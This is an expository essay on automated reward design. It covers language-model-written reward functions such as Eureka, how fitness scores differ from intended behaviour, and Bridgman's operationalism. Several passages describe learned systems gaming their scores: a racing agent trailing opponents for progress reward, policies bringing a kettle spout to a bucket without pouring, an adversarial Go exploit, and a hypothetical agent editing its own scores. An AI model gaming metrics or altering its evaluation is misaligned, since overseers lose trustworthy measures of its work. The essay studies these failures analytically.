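# Automated Objective Design and the Source of Its Ground Truth

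## Rewards, fitness scores and intended behaviour

Automated objective design is the use of AI models to write the goals on which other AI systems train. It grew out of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and is trained to maximise their total. A rule called the reward function calculates those rewards. For decades people wrote reward functions by hand. Since about 2023 researchers have increasingly had language models write them, mostly for simulated robots. The model proposes a reward function, a robot trains on it, and the model revises it based on the result. This saves a great deal of labour, but it requires a standard for judging the proposed reward functions, and the source of that standard is much less settled than the rest of the procedure.

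### Learning from reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model almost exactly the instruction "Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible", together with code from a simulator that contains a two-legged robot. At each time step, the simulator describes the robot's state in 108 numbers, including the height of the torso and the angles of the joints. The learning system responds with an action, which is 21 numbers that drive the joints. The simulator then works out how the body moves, and the reward function turns what has just happened into a single number. A policy is what the system has learned to do in each situation. Mathematically, it is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

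Training runs the policy many times and shifts it, a little at a time, towards actions that led to more reward. The quantity it tries to maximise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the first and second actions, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value, but with γ at 0.8 it counts for almost nothing. Many problems arise because people who write rewards tend to think of them as marks for good and bad moments, whereas the algorithm optimises only their discounted sum.

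The obvious reward for any task is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. The Go program AlphaGo learned from a similar reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). Practitioners call such rewards sparse, and they are often hard to learn from. A system that never succeeds gets 0 on every attempt, so the reward doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. When OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 on wins and losses alone, it learned an order of magnitude more slowly than with a reward that also gave credit for intermediate signals in the game. Designers therefore usually write dense rewards, which give partial credit along the way. For the humanoid, that might mean points for staying upright.

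However, a system can collect partial credit without pursuing the goal its designers intended. In Mathewson's account of Sony's work on the racing game Gran Turismo, the driving system earned reward for progress round the track and lost it for hitting walls or sliding. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and gather progress reward without risking the collision that overtaking might bring. The developers noticed and added a reward for passing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compare automated methods, describes the general problem as a trade-off between two extremes: rewards that are easy to optimise but pull behaviour away from the designer's aim, and faithful rewards that are too sparse to teach anything.

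### The reward design problem

If the reward that teaches best need not be the thing the designer cares about, it helps to have two separate numbers. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the separation by analogy with evolution. An animal finds food rewarding, and may find exploration rewarding too. Neither is the same thing as reproductive success, but natural selection favours animals whose rewards lead to it. In their computational version, a search runs through many reward functions and keeps the one whose learner ends up with the highest fitness. Later work writes the problem like this:

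choose R from 𝓡 to maximise E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward function, and 𝓡 is the set of all candidates. A is the learning procedure, and A(R) is the policy it returns after training on R in a given environment. F is the fitness score, which assigns each policy one number for how good it is. E is the expected value, an average over the randomness in training. The formula needs it because the same R can yield a good policy on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

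One maximisation is nested inside another. Within A, training increases the return under R. Outside it, the designer compares the finished policies by F alone, regardless of how much reward each collected under its own R. With a perfect learner, the outer search would often be unnecessary, because the designer could train directly on F whenever F can be written as a reward summed over time. The search is useful because real learners are limited, which also means that the R that yields the highest F depends on A.

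*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tests how strongly the ranking of reward functions depends on the learner. The experiments use Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and F counts the time steps on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained learners on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by F, then changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function did roughly five to twenty times as well with γ at 0.8 as with γ at 0.99. So it makes little sense to call a reward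 function good without specifying the learner that will use it. All these comparisons use the same F, which the formula takes as given.

### The reward design loop by hand

No one can solve the problem for a running robot with pencil and paper, since finding out what A(R) does takes a training run. Practitioners go round a loop instead. *A Bird's-Eye View* divides it into five stages, and they fit the old manual practice well enough:

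1. Generate. The designer writes a reward for the humanoid: forward speed, say, plus a bonus for each step without a fall, minus a charge for effort.
2. Screen. Before paying for a training run, the designer looks for bugs, and may check on recorded clips that the reward ranks a decent run above a tumble.
3. Train. A learning algorithm produces a policy from the reward, typically over a million or more simulated time steps.
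4. Evaluate. The designer reads off the robot's speed and watches it move.
5. Select. The designer keeps the best reward so far, changes a weight or adds a term, and goes round again.

Researchers jokingly call this trial-and-error design of rewards "graduate student descent". In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards suboptimal. (No whole number out of 24 comes to 89%, so presumably not everyone answered that question.) The sample is small, but a review of published work on self-driving cars supports the finding about trial and error. According to Booth and colleagues, every publication reviewed in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reported designing its reward this way.

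Experts sometimes write a reward for the wrong task, which is worse than writing a suboptimal one. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best Hungry Thirsty learner they could. In 53% of cases the final reward function failed to encode the task, meaning that for some placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward was not the best policy under F. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, that being both was worst and should earn −1, and that being hungry but not thirsty (0.3) was better than being thirsty but not hungry (−0.35). These values are sensible as ratings of individual moments, but when they are summed over time, the best policy is to drink forever. A learner that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that leaves to eat risks growing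 thirsty far from the water and losing 1 on every step of the way back.

The mistake was detectable because someone had written F down beforehand. Often nobody has, and then the designer needs another check. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied one for the screening stage in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, using a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of its reward without training any policies between adjustments. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the clip a domain expert preferred in each pair, and the return their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward's ranking of the pairs agreed with the expert's. Policies trained on their final rewards touched down on the target in 63% of trials, against 20% for the other group. With groups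 of only six and five people, the true size of that gap is very uncertain. Tuning was laborious in both groups, as participants changed the weights about 44 times with the score and 50 times without it. The expert also co-wrote the paper. The agreement score replaced a written F with this one person's judgement of which landing looked better, so it could be no sounder than that judgement.

The evaluation stage of the manual loop constantly relies on such judgement, usually without anyone remarking on it. A designer who sees the humanoid reach a high speed while thrashing about on its side will reject that reward, because she considers her own idea of running as well as the speed. When a program runs the loop and selects rewards by F alone, as the system in *Eureka* does in its main experiments, it considers only the speed.

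### A sentence, a score and a gait

The humanoid task therefore involves three things that are easy to confuse. The task description, "Make the humanoid run forward as fast as possible," tells a model what the trained system should do. The score is the robot's mean forward speed. *Eureka* defines the fitness function for this task as the current distance minus the previous distance, or the ground gained per time step. The intended behaviour is the gait the designer has in mind, including the parts nobody has written down. Presumably the robot should run upright on alternating feet, with its arms under some control, and without falling at the end.

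Even the task description and the fitness score do not match. Ma and colleagues used the description "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", without the word "forward", so the direction comes only from the score. The score has no term for running, so a robot that leaps earns the same credit as one that sprints at the same speed. A robot with a steady stride that goes slightly slower scores lower than either, though the designer might prefer it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness score may not fully align with human intent, and they give "running with natural gait" as an example of something hard to express as a fitness function.

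*A Bird's-Eye View* draws a similar distinction with a robot arm. The objective is to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The task description, "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", omits the two seconds. The benchmark score F is the fraction of attempts that achieve a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give F = 0.8, and a hold counts even if the arm jerks repeatedly. The description and the score each leave out a different part of the aim.

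### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Writers on reward design often use the term "ground truth", which has at least three meanings. In its weakest sense, it means whatever label or score a procedure treats as correct. Ma and colleagues use it this way when they call F the ground-truth metric. Their search takes F as given and counts a reward as better if it produces a higher F, so the term does not imply that F deserves to be trusted.

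The phrase can also refer to the reference reward, the hand-written reward function supplied with a benchmark environment. Mathewson uses it this way when noting that a reward belonging to the environment lets researchers compare many learners against a "single ground-truth definition". This is convenient, but a reference reward is still designed by hand, with partial credit and hand-chosen weights, through the same trial and error that the survey describes. In *Eureka*, the reference rewards are baselines that the machine-written rewards are meant to beat on F. One of the search methods in *A Bird's-Eye View* instead uses the reference reward to rank its candidates, so the reference reward serves as F.

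In its strongest sense, "ground truth" means the intended behaviour itself, which all the scores are supposed to track. Most readers probably understand the term this way, but no file in the simulator contains the intended behaviour. A sentence such as "the new reward outperforms the human one according to the ground truth" can be correct in the weak sense without showing whether the robot runs as anybody wanted.

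The analogy with evolution also fails here, because natural selection has no designer whose wishes reproductive success could fail to match. It would be odd to ask whether an animal's fitness was the right fitness, but an engineer chooses F to serve a separate aim and can choose wrongly. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their grid world let them assume a true performance metric, and that specifying one is itself hard in many settings. In the manual loop, the designer could compensate for a poor F by watching the robot. Once a machine writes R, trains on it and picks the winner, something must still determine F, whether a formula set in advance, an evaluator who watches the behaviour, or the wording of the task. Each of these options leaves open what would make F right.

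## Searching for a reward function with a fixed score

If F is fixed before the search starts, a program can design the reward function by itself, by trying candidates and comparing their scores. Researchers had such programs years before language models could write code. An early one tried every candidate, in worlds small enough to make that possible.

### Every reward in a small world

The Hungry Thirsty world in Booth and colleagues' experiments comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who searched for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness in that world. The world is a 6×6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. Food and water are in corners that change from one simulated life to the next, and each life lasts 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step, while after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1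 on each step. As in the later experiments, fitness counts only the steps without hunger, so drinking does not directly increase it.

The search covered 3,240 reward functions of the same four-number kind, with values between −1 and 1. For each function, the program trained creatures by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much discounted reward will follow each action in each state. It repeated this in many sampled worlds and averaged the fitness. This reward function came out on top:

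| State of the creature | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1.0 |

Singh and colleagues compared the reward functions in their search with fitness-based rewards, which give one value for steps without hunger and another for all other steps. Many functions beat the best fitness-based reward throughout the creature's life, and all of them gave a lower reward for being both hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. In the best function, the difference was 0.04. Some other functions rewarded not being thirsty so highly that the creatures ate too rarely.

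The thirst penalty helps because the creature learns slowly and has a short life. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking itself earns no reward, so each creature needs many trips to discover that a drink makes a later meal possible. The penalty builds in this fact, which holds in every world, so each creature only has to learn where the food and water are in its own. The penalty should not be read as a better statement of the goal, because its benefit depends on the kind of learner.

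A second experiment, with 54,000 candidate rewards, shows the same thing more clearly. Food sits in two closed boxes and escapes unless the creature eats on the step right after it opens one. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so fitness stays at zero until then whatever the creature does. The winning reward penalized hunger less beside a half-open box (−0.01) than elsewhere (−0.05). Creatures with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared.

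Exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as reward functions take in more information. If the reward may also depend on the creature's position, there are 36 × 4 = 144 situations, and allowing just two possible reward values for each gives more than 10⁴³ functions. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, therefore evolved reward functions as small programs. Genetic programming keeps the programs that score well, randomly changes or recombines parts of them, and scores the offspring. The programs could use hunger, thirst and position, and their output was added to the usual task reward. In an unchanging Hungry Thirsty world, the gain was statistically significant but looks slight. It was larger when the world changed or the creatures had short lives, which fits the idea that a good reward mostly saves the learner time.

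### Eureka, line by line

Most random changes to a program are useless, and testing each one takes a training run. A language model can draw on the environment's code and some knowledge of what a torso or a door handle is for, so its changes are more likely to help. Ma and colleagues built *Eureka* on this advantage, using GPT-4 to write the reward functions.

The algorithm requires a sentence describing the task, the environment's code, a language model with a starting prompt, and the fitness function F. In these experiments, the benchmark supplies F. A script trims the code to the part that computes the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. The starting prompt is nearly the same for every task. It contains general tips, a ban on input variables that the code does not define, and an instruction to return each component of the reward separately as well as the total. The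 model gets the task description and the trimmed code, but not the formula for F.

The search then runs for five rounds. In each round, the program prompts the model for 16 reward functions. All 16 come from the same prompt, but they differ because the model samples its words at random. Some crash, though Ma and colleagues found that 16 were enough to include at least one that ran in the first round on every task. The simulator trains a policy on each working candidate, and the program computes F for each policy. The code of the candidate with the highest F goes back to the model with written feedback, and the model writes the next 16 candidates to improve on it. After the last round, the program returns the highest-scoring reward function from any round. With five independent searches per task, each task could take up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs.

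The feedback, which the paper calls reward reflection, lists the value of each reward component at intervals during training, along with F. Standing advice after the numbers tells the model to rewrite the whole function if success rates stay near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training. In one humanoid search, the best reward function from the second round rewarded forward speed and a high torso. The speed component climbed from about 1 to over 200, while the torso component stayed near 3.3. The model concluded that the torso component was having little effect, rescaled both components, and added a penalty for energy use. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

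The model could have learned from F alone that its reward was mediocre, but not why. When Ma and colleagues removed the component figures and left only F in the feedback, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The written feedback therefore has a large effect on what the model tries next, but it is not used to choose the winning candidate.

Another example in the paper shows how little the selection depends on whether a reward works as described. For a task in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation, the model added a term described as a penalty for large angular velocities. In the code, the penalty applies when the spin rate exceeds 5 and equals exp(−10 × (rate − 5)). It is nearly 1 just above the threshold and about 0.00005 at a rate of 6, so it penalizes slightly excessive spin the most and fast spin hardly at all, the reverse of its stated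 purpose. F nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so by the algorithm's rule the new reward is better than the old one.

### What the 83% and the 52% count

Ma and colleagues tested *Eureka* on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and twenty from a benchmark for pairs of robot hands. The paper reports that *Eureka*'s rewards outperform those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% figure seems to include ties, because the paper's fuller results say that *Eureka* matches or exceeds the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the other 20, and 24 out of 29 is 83%.

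The second figure rests on this ratio:

(F with *Eureka*'s reward − F with the sparse reward) / |F with the human reward − F with the sparse reward|

The sparse reward here is F itself, used directly to train a policy. A score of 0 means *Eureka* did no better than this sparse reward, and 1 means it equalled the human reward, so an improvement of 52% corresponds to an average of about 1.52. A few tasks gave extreme values, including 11.98 for one reward for opening a cabinet drawer, and Ma and colleagues limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

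Every quantity in the ratio is a value of F, and F also determines which of ten saved policies represents each training run. This is appropriate for the claim that *Eureka* finds rewards with higher F. The researchers retrained each final reward five times, which guards against a reward that scored highest in its round by luck, and they kept training settings that suited the human rewards. But the 83% and the 52% would be the same even if F measured the wrong thing.

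In the kettle task, F is far from the task description, which asks two hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. F is 1 when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket and 0 otherwise, with no term for water. In a variant of the search that started from the human-written reward, one round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. This rate measures how often the policies brought the spout to the bucket, so it can't establish whether any of them poured water.

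### Rewards that disagree with the human ones

Ma and colleagues checked whether the model was merely reproducing familiar rewards by computing *Eureka*'s reward and the human reward for each situation that arose in training, then correlating the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet the policy trained on *Eureka*'s reward scored much better than the one trained on the human reward. The drawer reward that scored 11.98, for example, had a correlation of −0.30.

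That reward has three terms. Two increase as the gripper and its fingers get closer to the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is exp(20 × opening), which equals 1 when the drawer is shut and exceeds 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, the threshold for success under F. Once the drawer starts to move, the other two terms hardly affect the total. The reward evidently worked for training this learner to open drawers, though an experienced designer might well avoid letting one term swamp the others.

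Ma and colleagues suggest that such rewards reveal counterintuitive design principles. Some may, but the result doesn't require a deep principle, because the winning reward in Singh and colleagues' search had already included a thirst penalty that appears nowhere in the fitness. If the reward function were the specification, a negative correlation with the experts' version would be alarming, since it would suggest that the robot was training for something close to the opposite of what they asked. In *Eureka* the negative correlation is harmless, at least as far as F is concerned, because the model could write any reward and the search kept whichever one led to the highest F.

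### The score as the specification

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a model writes three rewards for the humanoid, and training on them produces one robot that leaps, one that sprints and one that jogs. The simulator measures each gait's speed and violence, the latter perhaps as the average force of the joints' sudden movements, in arbitrary units. The table ranks the three policies by speed alone and then by speed minus a penalty for violence, at two sizes of penalty.

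| Gait | Speed | Violence | F = speed | F = speed − 0.5 × violence | F = speed − 2 × violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 6.0 | 5.0 | **6.0** | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| Sprint | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| Jog | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.75 | **3.0** |

Each formula gives a different winner, even though the reward writer, its prompt, the three reward functions and the three trained policies are the same in every column. With these numbers, the leap wins when the weight on violence is below 1/6, the sprint wins between 1/6 and 1, and the jog wins above 1. Somebody has to choose this weight, and in doing so they decide how the robot will run, even if they don't realize it.

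In a real search the effect would compound, because the second round starts from the winner of the first and the feedback includes F. A search that selects by speed would go on to look for better leaps, while the penalised version would look for better sprints or jogs.

The door tasks in *Eureka*'s benchmark come close to a real example of this conflict. The description of DoorCloseInward calls for a closed door to be opened, and its F is 1 when the door-handle distance is below 0.5. The description of DoorOpenInward calls for an open door to be closed, and its F is 1 when that distance is above 0.5. The distance is presumably the gap between the handles of a double door. If so, each score rewards the opposite of what its description specifies, and the search would keep a reward that followed the score over one that followed the description.

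### Where policies tie

F gives no reason, however, to choose between two policies with the same score. Ties are common because F records only success or failure on nearly all of the two-handed tasks. Small differences in score are often no more informative, since *Eureka* scores each candidate from a single training run, and another run with the same reward could reverse the order.

In these cases the reward function determines how the robot behaves, and part of that function comes from what the model tends to write. The humanoid's F includes nothing about posture or energy, but the model added terms for both, presumably because people who write rewards for walking robots often do. The resulting gait depends on the model's training data as well as on F.

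The task description can enter by the same route. *R2E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) shows the successive rewards that its search produced for lifting a pot. The benchmark's description says to grasp the pot with two hands, but the F that Ma and colleagues list for the task checks only whether the pot is close to its target. One of the rewards reintroduces the two-handed requirement through a symmetry term, which is meant to prevent one-handed grasping, according to a comment in the code.

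The environment's code limits what can come back in this way, since a reward can use only the variables that the code provides. Another reward for the same pot includes a comment suggesting a bonus for smooth hand movement. According to the comment, hand velocities are not available, so the reward uses a term that discourages needless movement after the grasp instead. Whoever chose the simulator's variables years earlier was not thinking about gentleness, but that choice affects how gentle the robots can be.

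All these influences last only if they do not lower F too much. The energy penalty stayed in the humanoid's reward because F went up. Had it slowed the robot, a faster candidate would have replaced it, even though viewers may prefer the slower gait, as most did when Ma and colleagues had a person supply the feedback instead. More search also weakens the influence of the model's habits. Suppose only one in 20 of the rewards the model writes leads to leaping. Then 16 independent attempts will find the leap 56% of the time, and 80 will find it 98% of the time. If leaping has the highest F, a long search will probably return it, although the model rarely proposes it. For the same reason, *Eureka* can tolerate so many programs that crash.

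### Searches in 2026

Most work since *Eureka* has tried to get more out of each training run. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and uses F to decide which branches to extend. Chang and colleagues give one language model three roles. An Explorer writes unusual rewards, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one so far, and an Evolver combines parts of two good ones. Each round still has 16 candidates, of which the Explorer writes 12 in the second round and none by the fifth. A shared pool keeps the five rewards with the highest F so far.

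The Guardian's prompt includes instructions to favor stability and smoothness, a suggestion to add small penalties on velocities and changes of action, and a warning against reward hacking. On many of the tasks, this guidance covers aspects of the robot's movement that F does not measure. But it affects only the rewards the Guardian writes. Those rewards enter the pool on the same terms as all the others, and the final output is the reward in the pool with the highest F.

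Chang and colleagues measured how much better searching for a reward works than training on F directly. In one task, a robot hand turns an object to one target orientation after another, and F counts consecutive successes. Policies trained on F averaged 0.06, compared with 11.4 for those trained on the human reward and 23.4 for those trained on the reward from the three-role search.

Their overall comparison depends heavily on one task. Across six Isaac tasks, the three-role search had an average normalised score of 2.49, against 2.15 for *RF-Agent* and 1.46 for *Eureka*. More than half of the 2.49 comes from the cabinet drawer task. The human reward scored only 0.123 there, so a perfect 1.0 counts as about 8.1 times the human result, and Chang and colleagues' averages have no upper limit like the one Ma and colleagues used. Without that task, the three-role search has a much smaller lead,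 averaging about 1.36 against 1.26 for *RF-Agent*. Even when F is fixed, the way researchers combine its values across tasks can change how large an advance appears.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over parts of rewards. It keeps a pool of named modules, which the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. If every new version of the pool scores too far below the best result so far, the program returns to the previous pool. Across 17 tasks, the method's average was 25.2% above the best rival's on the tasks the paper groups as locomotion and 6.6% above on manipulation, although it came first on only two of the ten manipulation tasks.

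F shapes the reward more directly in this method than in *Eureka*. Each module's weight depends partly on the model's assessment of the module and partly on how closely the module's reward tracked F during training. This correlation is a rough guide to how much a module helped, because many quantities rise together as a policy improves, and a module's reward can rise with F even if the module contributed nothing.

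Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The reduced versions often selected rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the longer final training. This is a common problem when picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. A fresh training run reveals that luck but can't reveal a badly chosen F, because the final test uses the same F as the search.

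Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, hand over the search strategy as well. They found that score-based rules waste most of what a search learns. In a tree search over seven two-handed tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. In their own system, a language model agent works in a folder that contains every past candidate with its score, training curves and error messages. It decides which of them to read, keeps notes on what it thinks is going wrong, and writes the next batch. For the same number of evaluations, its success rate on manipulation tasks was 29.9% above the average of the rival methods. (That is a softer comparison than one with the best rival.)

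The agent knows the evaluation metric from its task specification but cannot change it. A separate program trains and scores the candidates, and the agent has no tool that can run this program and no way to alter the recorded scores. Li and colleagues give the agent wide freedom in how it searches but fix what counts as a good result. This separation is sensible, because an agent that could edit its own scores could raise them more easily that way than by designing rewards. It also means that the agent cannot correct any mistake in F.

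The three-role search, the module pool, *RF-Agent* and Li and colleagues' agent all still rank candidates by a given score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tabulates 12 methods, most of which (eight) rank by the benchmark score. One exception is *RDA* (2026), which has a vision-language model look at the robot's behaviour.

A version of *Eureka* in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It uses GPT-6 Astra and searches only two rounds of two candidates each. The model compares the candidates using their component statistics and task evaluation results, then picks the winner by judgment rather than by formula and decides how to build the next round. It could in principle choose a candidate with a slightly lower score if the other figures looked better, as a human designer might. But the researchers fix the task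 evaluation before the reward search begins.

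## Whether a score can define success

Someone running one of these searches could refuse to defend F, on the grounds that success at the humanoid task is whatever the formula for F measures, so the formula can be neither correct nor incorrect. The physicist Percy Bridgman once took a similar position about every scientific concept.

### One word for several measurements

At Harvard, Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had no ready way to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his philosophy partly to this problem and partly to Einstein, who had shown that physicists talked about distant events being simultaneous without ever having specified how to tell. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that any concept means no more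 than the set of operations people use to measure it, a view philosophers call operationalism.

Bridgman held that different operations give different concepts, and that strictly each should have its own name. His main example was length, a word we use for the results of several different operations. To measure a table, you lay a ruler along it. To measure the distance to the Moon, you time a light signal there and back, which takes about 2.6 seconds, and multiply half that time by the speed of light. A signal to a distant star would take too long to return, so astronomers rely on longer chains of inference.

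He did allow scientists to keep a single name across two procedures if their results agreed within experimental error wherever both applied, as they would if surveyors measured a valley with rulers and also with light. Even then, he saw the agreement as a practical reason to share the name, and doubted that scientists could safely infer a single underlying quantity from it.

Psychologists took up the idea enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the version that psychology undergraduates learn, in which anger can't be measured directly, so a researcher measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and takes that as the operational definition of anger. A fitness score is the same kind of definition. The humanoid's F replaces "runs fast" with the ground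 gained per time step. Anyone with the simulator can compute F and get the same answer, which is an advantage over arguing about which robot runs better.

### What the critics objected to, and what Bridgman gave up

Donald Gillies objected in 1972 that, on the strict view that a measurement procedure defines its concept, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid, because it is valid automatically. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, gives the example of a barometer, which would measure atmospheric pressure faithfully by definition. A second instrument couldn't expose a fault in the first, because the two would be measuring different quantities.

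Carl Hempel objected that each new way of measuring length or temperature would add another concept, without end, whereas science tries to explain many phenomena with few concepts. He also pointed out that scientists often change how they measure something as their theories improve, which makes little sense if the old measure was the meaning of the term. Bridgman had a fair answer to part of this. He didn't deny that several procedures might measure the same thing, but he thought somebody had to show it first.

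*Operationism again* extends the point to cases where nobody would think of demanding a demonstration. When two people measure a table, or one person measures it twice with the same ruler, we can count these as two measurements of one length only if we already think of length as something apart from the measuring. Bridgman could reply that both are instances of a single type of operation. But then he needs a reason to ignore a change of person or day while treating the change from ruler to light signal as important, and it is hard to see how the operations themselves could supply one.

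By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that equating meanings with operations went too far. He wrote that we know what a person means by a term when we know the conditions under which that person would use it, and measuring is only one such occasion. At a 1953 symposium he compared operationalism to a Frankenstein that had got away from him.

A more modest version survives in psychology. Feest (2005) argues in *Operationism in psychology* that scientists who gave operational definitions were partially and provisionally specifying how they used a concept, by naming the signs they would go by. One of Feest's examples is implicit memory. As Feest explained to Sutton (2025) in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, researchers first identified it as the kind of memory that shows up in priming tests, where, for example, an earlier encounter with a word makes a later task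 easier. This definition let them start studying implicit memory before they understood it, without committing them to the view that it is a test result.

Both versions can also be applied to AI. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that researchers choose. Although this could be read as Bridgman's 1927 position, the weaker reading, that the choice of procedure limits what researchers can claim to have found, seems better. This is because Perrier also wants results that different groups can compare and calibrate, and calibration requires something that two procedures both measure.

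### A dilemma for fitness scores

On the strict version, F defines success, so no policy can cheat F, a consequence few engineers would accept. The hands that bring the kettle's spout to the bucket without pouring anything have succeeded completely, and the leaping humanoid is the best runner if it is the fastest. "Reward hacking", meaning getting a high score through behaviour the designers did not want, could not happen to F. If a policy can cheat F, the people who call it cheating must be applying some standard besides F. Ma and colleagues' caveat about human intent commits them to this second view.

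A determined operationalist could answer that a designer watching a video clip is also carrying out an operation, since Bridgman counted mental operations as well as physical ones. There would then be two concepts, success by F and success by inspection, and "cheating" would be our word for cases where the two procedures give different results. But a difference in results is symmetrical, so it can't account for the asymmetry in cheating. When the robot leaps, the designer thinks about changing F to suit her idea of running, not the reverse. She treats inspection as having authority over F, and nothing in the description of the two procedures explains why.

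The second alternative implies only that the designers have enough of a standard to reject this behaviour, not that they have a complete one in their heads. People can recognise a clumsy translation without being able to state the rules for a good one. Similarly, the designers may have had no opinion about how the robot should move its arms until they saw it flail.

Feest's reading suggests that, under these conditions, the designers can sensibly take ground gained as a sign of running for now and change the formula when it misleads them. Someone must be able to notice when it does. Between experiments, a psychologist can decide that loudness is a poor sign of anger, perhaps after meeting someone who goes quiet when furious. But *Eureka*'s program applies the same F to every candidate in every round, so a definition that the designers regard as provisional stays fixed until the search ends.

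### Go and the standard metre

In some activities, a score does define success. AlphaGo's reward recorded only whether it won, and winning at Go means finishing ahead under the rules. A half-point win after an hour of ugly moves counts as much as a fifty-point win.

Even in Go, somebody had to choose the scoring rules. Human players normally settle the end of a game by agreeing which stones are dead, but a program in training needs a score it can compute. Mathewson points out that AlphaGo trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which can score any game, and that most rule sets give the same result in most cases but differ in rare ones. One difference is that Tromp–Taylor counts every stone left on the board as alive, including stones that any two people would remove as dead. In 2022 a group including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go system, by exploiting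 this difference. The program placed a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed, and under the rules much of that territory no longer counted. Some players objected that this was not a real victory. It was a victory under Tromp–Taylor, so their objection must be that those rules, in that position, don't match the game they had in mind.

Once people have settled on a rule set, the score defines winning, but they can still ask whether they chose the right rules. In Go that rarely matters, because winning at Go didn't exist before the rules, so the rules had nothing to misdescribe. But people wanted machines that could walk and pour long before anyone wrote an F for either task, so an F can misdescribe what they wanted.

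The standard metre looks like a purer case of definition by decree. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was the length marked on a particular bar in Paris. Wittgenstein claimed that this bar is the one thing we can't say is a metre long and can't say isn't. The philosopher Pollock defended the claim in 2004, arguing that measuring means comparing an object with an arbitrary standard, and that it makes no sense to compare the standard with itself.

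Maguire and Maguire (2018), in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards*, reply that only the position of the marks was arbitrary. The makers chose a hard alloy of platinum and iridium because earlier bars had worn down with use, and at different rates in different countries. They gave the bar an X-shaped cross-section to resist twisting, and a later agreement specified that it rest on two cylinders 571 millimetres apart. These choices were meant to keep the bar stable, a purpose outside the definition. A dictator could decree that the length of his beard is the unit, but bridges built to that standard might fall down. In 1960 the standards body replaced the bar with a wavelength of light from krypton atoms, and in 1983 with the distance light travels in a given time. Anyone could then measure the old bar against a more stable standard.

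Maguire and Maguire conclude that Wittgenstein was wrong. They are right that a stipulated standard can be a bad one, but a narrower point of his still holds. While the bar defined the metre, comparing it with itself could not have revealed any fault, so the evidence had to come from other objects and methods. Similarly, computing F on more policies will never show that F is the wrong score.

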